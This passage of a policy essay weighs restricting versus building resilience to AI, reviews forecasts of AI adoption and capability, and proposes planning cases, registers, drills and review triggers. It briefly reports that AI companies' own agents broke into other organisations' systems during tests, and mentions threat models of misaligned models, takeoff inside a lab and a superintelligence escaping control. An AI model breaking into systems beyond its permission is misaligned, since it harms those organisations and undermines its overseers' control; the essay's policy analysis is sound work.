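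Competition with rival countries, which advocates of fast development often cite, is a weak reason to put AI into hospitals quickly. A country doesn't become less safe because another country's hospitals have more AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that accidents mostly hurt the country that has them, and that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks, weapons and frontier development, where a rival's progress can be dangerous in itself.

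### Restriction or resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case against heavy restrictions in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of expected harm, not harm that has already happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
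- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers or executive orders.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they think an intervention needs stronger reasons the more of these marks it has. A general ban on downloadable models by executive order would have all three. Illinois's therapy law has fewer, because the legislature passed it in the usual way and it applies to companies that would themselves provide the therapy.

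Their main objection to keeping powerful AI in a few hands is that it won't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, yet controlling them has still taken treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main methods are widely known and rivals catch up within months. A government determined to keep control would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to the best ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. The US government once tried something similar with encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

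They also argue that limiting the number of AI developers would make more people rely on the same models, so a flaw in one model would affect more people. A licensing system meant to prevent disasters could therefore make common-mode failures worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. For computer security, that means paying people who report flaws, testing systems with AI and repairing them faster, especially in schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological attacks, it means checking who orders synthetic DNA and dangerous materials. Most of these measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose regulation within sectors, and they credit federal, state and local policymakers with a small but helpful part in making driverless cars safer, partly because companies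 knew they could lose their permits, as Cruise did.

People who want a pause or a licensing system have several good replies. Companies need permission to sell a new drug or fly a new airliner, so precaution is normal where a product can kill many people. The groups suing in California can also argue that AI has already caused harm, and that AI companies are directly responsible for some of it because their own agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Thompson, whose argument prompted the 2026 essay, thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities a new model will have.

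Resilience also takes time and ordinary policymaking, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government is bad at. A small hospital can't repair its software before the next model arrives unless someone funds the work. Resilience also offers much less protection against a superintelligence than against a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

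The most useful evidence in this dispute may be how long a restriction delays access to a dangerous capability. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, according to the House chairmen, an American AI company reported that a freely downloadable Chinese model was about as good at building complete cyberattacks. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that such restrictions last only months. But defenders can do a lot in five months, as the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's flaw-finding effort, showed. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Delay and resilience therefore work better together, and delay helps little unless someone funds the repairs.

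### If AI is embedded, shallow or confined

If AI is going to become deeply embedded, it will be easiest to set conditions before people depend on it. Afterwards, regulators will find it harder to threaten suppliers. California could suspend Cruise's permit because people had other ways to travel, but no government would lightly suspend a system that every hospital needed. This is a reason to require staged updates, practised fallbacks and a known list of suppliers now, even for tools that work well. The argument doesn't extend to a general ban, which would give up the benefits in every sector to prevent a problem that those conditions could greatly reduce.

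If AI use stays shallow, there is much less reason to slow it down. Hospitals could withdraw a faulty tool quickly, so in the example the tool would be worth using even if no one staged its updates. The main thing to control would be changes in the AI's authority. A hospital that wanted to let its AI order drugs as well as suggest them should have to show that the change was safe, as it would for a new tool.

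If AI stays confined to a few areas, rules for every critical sector would mostly burden places where it does little. Restrictions should then focus on the few places where AI has a lot of authority and is heavily depended on, which might be power grids, weapons or the AI companies themselves. A ban on AI in a weapon's final decision to fire could be justified even if no other part of the armed forces used AI.

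These three outcomes don't settle whether courts or governments should halt frontier development, because a fast takeoff wouldn't require AI to be widely used. A judge deciding whether a halt was necessary would learn more from how quickly AI is improving AI research. The answer would also depend on whether a halt in California would extend to developers in China.

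## How can safety plans be made while the answer is unsettled?

Firms have only recently become good at predicting their own use of AI, even six months ahead. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis published in July 2026, compares the AI use firms expected with the use they reported six months later. TechInformed gives some of the figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, a little over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

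A forecast of no change is a useful baseline for judging the firms' predictions about their AI use. In 2023, that forecast would have been 14 percentage points too low, about as inaccurate as the firms' prediction, which was at least 11 points too high. By late 2025, when about 18% of firms already used AI, a forecast of no change would have missed by about three points, and the firms missed by about one. The firms had learned something, but the Census Bureau had just changed its question, so the record on the new wording is very short. Firms in finance and professional services, two of the sectors that use AI most, still expected too little growth.

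The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the paper, reports that predictions of AI use were off by an average of no more than 2 percentage points. An error of 2 points is small now, but it was more than a fifth of the share of firms using AI when that share was below 10%.

Firms were worse at predicting what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where more firms wanted AI to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth didn't fall significantly compared with other industries. Those firms used older kinds of AI, and industry averages can hide differences between firms, but a planner should probably trust firms' forecasts of adoption more than their forecasts of its effects.

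### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI researchers, economists and policy specialists who regularly make forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected workers to use generative AI during 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts expected more than 30%, while the median member of the public expected 10%. A page on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, quotes the panel's forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

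The 2025 forecast was too low. AI CERTs, a training company, relays an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that the share had reached 5.7% by August 2025. The institute had told the experts that the share in 2024 was 2%, but the economists who produced that figure later revised it to about 4.1%. The experts therefore overestimated how fast AI use was growing, because they expected the share to double in about a year and it grew by about two fifths.

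These two errors could make the 2030 forecast look better than it was. According to FRED Blog, the share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, about 28% a year, it will reach 19% by the end of 2030. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach 12%, which is closer to the public's forecast. Two years of data can't show which path it is on.

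An outdated starting figure also contributed to a low forecast of AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of whom worked in or studied AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an OpenAI figure that was four months old. Even with the right figure, tripling the revenue, the high end of what many of them expected, would have given only about $19 billion. The same people overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

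Experts have more consistently underestimated what AI can do. In late 2025, a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems.

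The panel made a similar mistake the following spring. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

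Few forecasts cover delegated authority, but one about driverless taxis comes close. Driverless taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The institute's median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. A city would need very different plans for each figure, whether it was planning for taxi drivers' jobs or for a day when all the cars stop.

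### The 69-year gap

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is a delay between capability and use only if the later date includes the time needed to deploy the machines, as Sarma and colleagues interpret it.

That reading is doubtful, because both questions were about what machines could do, and the instructions were to ignore adoption. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job, and literal answers to the two questions should give almost the same date. Perhaps respondents thought of a surgeon's job as more than a list of tasks, or the word "occupation" made them think about hospitals and unions despite the instructions. Either way, much of the gap probably comes from the wording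 of the questions.

The gap is also unstable, having shrunk from 104 years to 69 in about a year. Sarma and colleagues report that, since the previous year's survey, the predicted date for AI being able to do every task had moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers surveyed gave their answers in 2023, before they had seen today's AI agents.

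A newer survey gives a similar date for capability but shows how uncertain that date is. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that beats nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. If AGI does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

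Wording can mislead the people who write the questions too. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. It corrected this in *Introducing LEAP*, because the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. A government that treated the 23% or the 69 years as a measurement could make a badly mistaken plan.

### Four cases to plan for

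Better forecasts of AI progress would settle only part of the disagreement about AI's economic effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts of these effects differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The experts included 69 leading economists and 52 AI specialists.

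A plan should therefore treat how fast capability grows and how widely AI is embedded as separate unknowns. In the table, fast growth means that AI speeds up AI research enough to fit several years' progress into one. Wide embedding means that most sectors give AI much of their work and would struggle without it. Embedding is narrow if only a few sectors rely on AI this way, even if most people sometimes use a chatbot.

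| Capability growth | Embedding | Main danger | Measures that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wide | Faulty or misaligned models get authority across society before anyone has tested them properly | Limits on what AI may do without approval, and a practised way to withdraw a model quickly |
| Fast | Narrow | A takeoff inside an AI company, or attackers with new models facing unprepared defenders | Outside inspection of the models companies use internally, laboratory security, and money for software repairs |
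| Slow | Wide | Common-mode failures, lost skills and gradual disempowerment | Staff who can work without AI, suppliers whose systems fail independently, and broad ownership of AI |
| Slow | Narrow | Local accidents with badly tested tools, and benefits that arrive late | Good trials, ordinary safety rules for each sector, and the removal of needless obstacles |

If AI capability grows fast and AI is widely embedded, some otherwise sensible precautions stop working. Suppose a tenth of hospitals try each new model for six months before the rest get it. If the supplier replaces its model every three months, each model is two versions out of date by the time its trial ends. Hospitals would have to refuse some updates or accept much shorter trials. A regulator could also let new models advise doctors immediately but delay permission for them to act alone.

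If AI capability grows fast but AI remains built into few activities, a hospital's fallback plan does not address the main danger, which is inside an AI company. The most useful people would be inspectors who can see unreleased models and engineers who can repair software before attackers exploit it. This situation could be short-lived. If very capable AI can install itself, as some forecasters expect, its use could become widespread before a government finishes hiring inspectors.

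Slow growth with wide embedding needs no new breakthrough. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Today's models could therefore take on much more work just because people get used to them. People would have plenty of time to prevent the loss of skills, but no single event would force them to act.

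If growth is slow and embedding is narrow, a planner's greatest risk is doing too much. The same survey found that only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, although a common measure of which jobs suit AI predicted 61%. The economists suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors hold back AI use in these jobs. If that caution lasts, an expensive licensing system for every hospital AI tool would achieve little.

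### Measures worth taking in all four cases

Four measures are useful whichever case turns out to be true, though not equally useful in each:

- **A register of where AI is used.** It would list each system in a critical sector, the model inside it, what it may do without approval and who can switch it off. If a model turns out to be faulty, a regulator can then call the right hospitals the same day. American federal agencies already publish lists of their AI uses. Where embedding is narrow, the register is short and cheap, but it still shows whether the few users include a power grid.
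- **Incident reporting.** A hospital that sees one strange prescription may dismiss it, while an office that receives a hundred similar reports can recognise a fault. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation, who get some protection from penalties for reporting their own mistakes. AI companies would need to report too, since some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during their tests.
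- **Tested fallback.** American hospitals test their emergency generators every month, because a generator that nobody has started for years may not start in a power cut. They could switch off an AI system for a day in the same way. The practice would also help if a cyberattack or a faulty update took down their other computers.
- **More than one supplier.** A second supplier helps if the first goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has an outage. It helps much less against mistakes that both companies' models make, and a hospital has to test two systems. This is the weakest of the four measures where embedding is narrow, except in places like power grids, where even a single failure could be disastrous.

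The drills should start early, while the staff who can do the work without AI are still there.

Sarma and colleagues recommend a different set of investments that would stay useful in any future. They want governments to have their own technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track AI capability and forums for international coordination. None of these depends on a particular design of AI. These investments would help most when capability grows fast, while registers and drills would help most when AI is widely embedded, so a government would do well to have both.

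Other measures are worthwhile only in some cases. A halt to frontier training makes sense mainly if capability would otherwise grow fast. A new tax system to replace lost wage taxes makes sense only if AI takes over a lot of work. Sarma and colleagues note that a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes slow change. They advise governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

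### Preparing too early or too late

Many people argue for preparing early because preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too soon. In Sarma and colleagues' version of the argument, a government that prepares in the 2020s for advanced AI that doesn't arrive until 2050 has only paid for its experts and testing laboratories early, while a government that is unprepared when advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s could face dangerous systems without safeguards.

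They also describe the objection that early preparation can itself do harm. Costly rules favour large companies over new ones, limits on open models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions can stop defenders from using the tools they need. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, people can use the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much to justify almost any precaution.

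A simple calculation shows how much this objection matters. Suppose preparing costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger arrives. It is worth doing if the chance of the danger is above 10%. Now suppose it also does 30 units of harm if the danger never arrives. If p is the chance that it does arrive, preparing is worth it only when:

p × 100 > 10 + (1 − p) × 30

This requires p to be above about 31%, three times the earlier figure. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the same person might support a register and oppose a licensing system. A register does little harm if the danger never comes, so even a small chance of danger justifies it. A licensing system that drove out small suppliers would be justified only if the danger were much more likely.

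Sarma and colleagues deal with the dispute by favouring measures that do reasonably well in several futures. This is sensible, but they admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, as some heads of AI companies predict, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. They therefore suggest starting at once with whatever can be finished quickly. For example, a hospital can hold its first drill within a month, while a new regulator may take years to set up.

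### Triggers for changing the plan

A planner can put off some costly measures if there will be enough warning. Sarma and colleagues propose using different warning signs for different dangers. Governments should act on security when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until the effects on jobs and wages are visible, but years before then, governments need to build the system to deliver it.

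Their examples of triggers include AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to drop plans that assume slow progress.

The second of these shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic but people still direct the research, so the company has passed 50% if one counts code but not if one counts decisions. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use such signs to decide when to reassess a plan.

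An automatic response can also be triggered by mistake. If a government had promised to act once 15% of firms used AI, the Census Bureau would have triggered the response in November 2025 just by broadening its survey question, which pushed the measured rate past 15%. But a promise only to reassess is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic, with a deadline and a published decision, and let the reviewers decide how to respond.

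### Signs to watch

The signs in the next table could prompt such a review. Their thresholds are judgements, chosen so that anyone with the data can check whether they have been reached.

| Sign | Latest reading | Threshold | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 | 12% by the end of 2028 | Embedding is becoming wide; below 9% would suggest that it is staying narrow |
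| Share of work tasks for which more than half of the people who do them use AI | Under 3% between August 2025 and May 2026 | 15% by the end of 2028 | AI is becoming a normal way to do particular tasks |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | 0.27% in late 2024 | 8% by the end of 2028 | People are delegating authority faster than superforecasters expected |
| Share of Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah that a doctor checks first | All of them in August 2026 | 10% or less | A regulator accepts AI's authority over routine medical decisions |
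| Large hospitals that can't keep urgent care going in a 24-hour drill without AI | No national figure | More than one in ten | Hospitals have become dependent on AI |
| METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving | Twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 | Bottom of the range above 2 in two assessments in a row | Capability growth is fast; a central estimate below 1.4 twice in a row would suggest that it is slow |

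The thresholds for work hours come from projecting the growth so far to the end of 2028. The share will be just under 12% if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, and a little over 9% if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points. A result between the two would leave the question open, and a planner should then keep the existing plan.

Planners should not switch from one case to another because of a single sign. The share of work hours that involve AI could pass 12% because people ask chatbots more questions, without AI gaining authority or people becoming more dependent on it. If the hospital drills also began to fail, the evidence for wide embedding would be much stronger. But one failed drill is enough reason for that hospital to hire more staff, whatever the national figures are.

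Some signs also need checking more often than others. A yearly survey is probably enough for work hours, which would take almost three years to double at the recent rate. It would be far too slow for a capability that doubles every six months, which could quadruple before the next survey came out. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for this reason, and want AI companies to track, in a common format, how much of their own research AI does.

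Governments are starting to collect more of the data they would need. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asks the main US statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The plan and two bills in Congress would create a research hub to coordinate the work. But jobs data would not show that a hospital with as many staff as before can no longer treat patients without AI, so the hub would also need the results of the drills.
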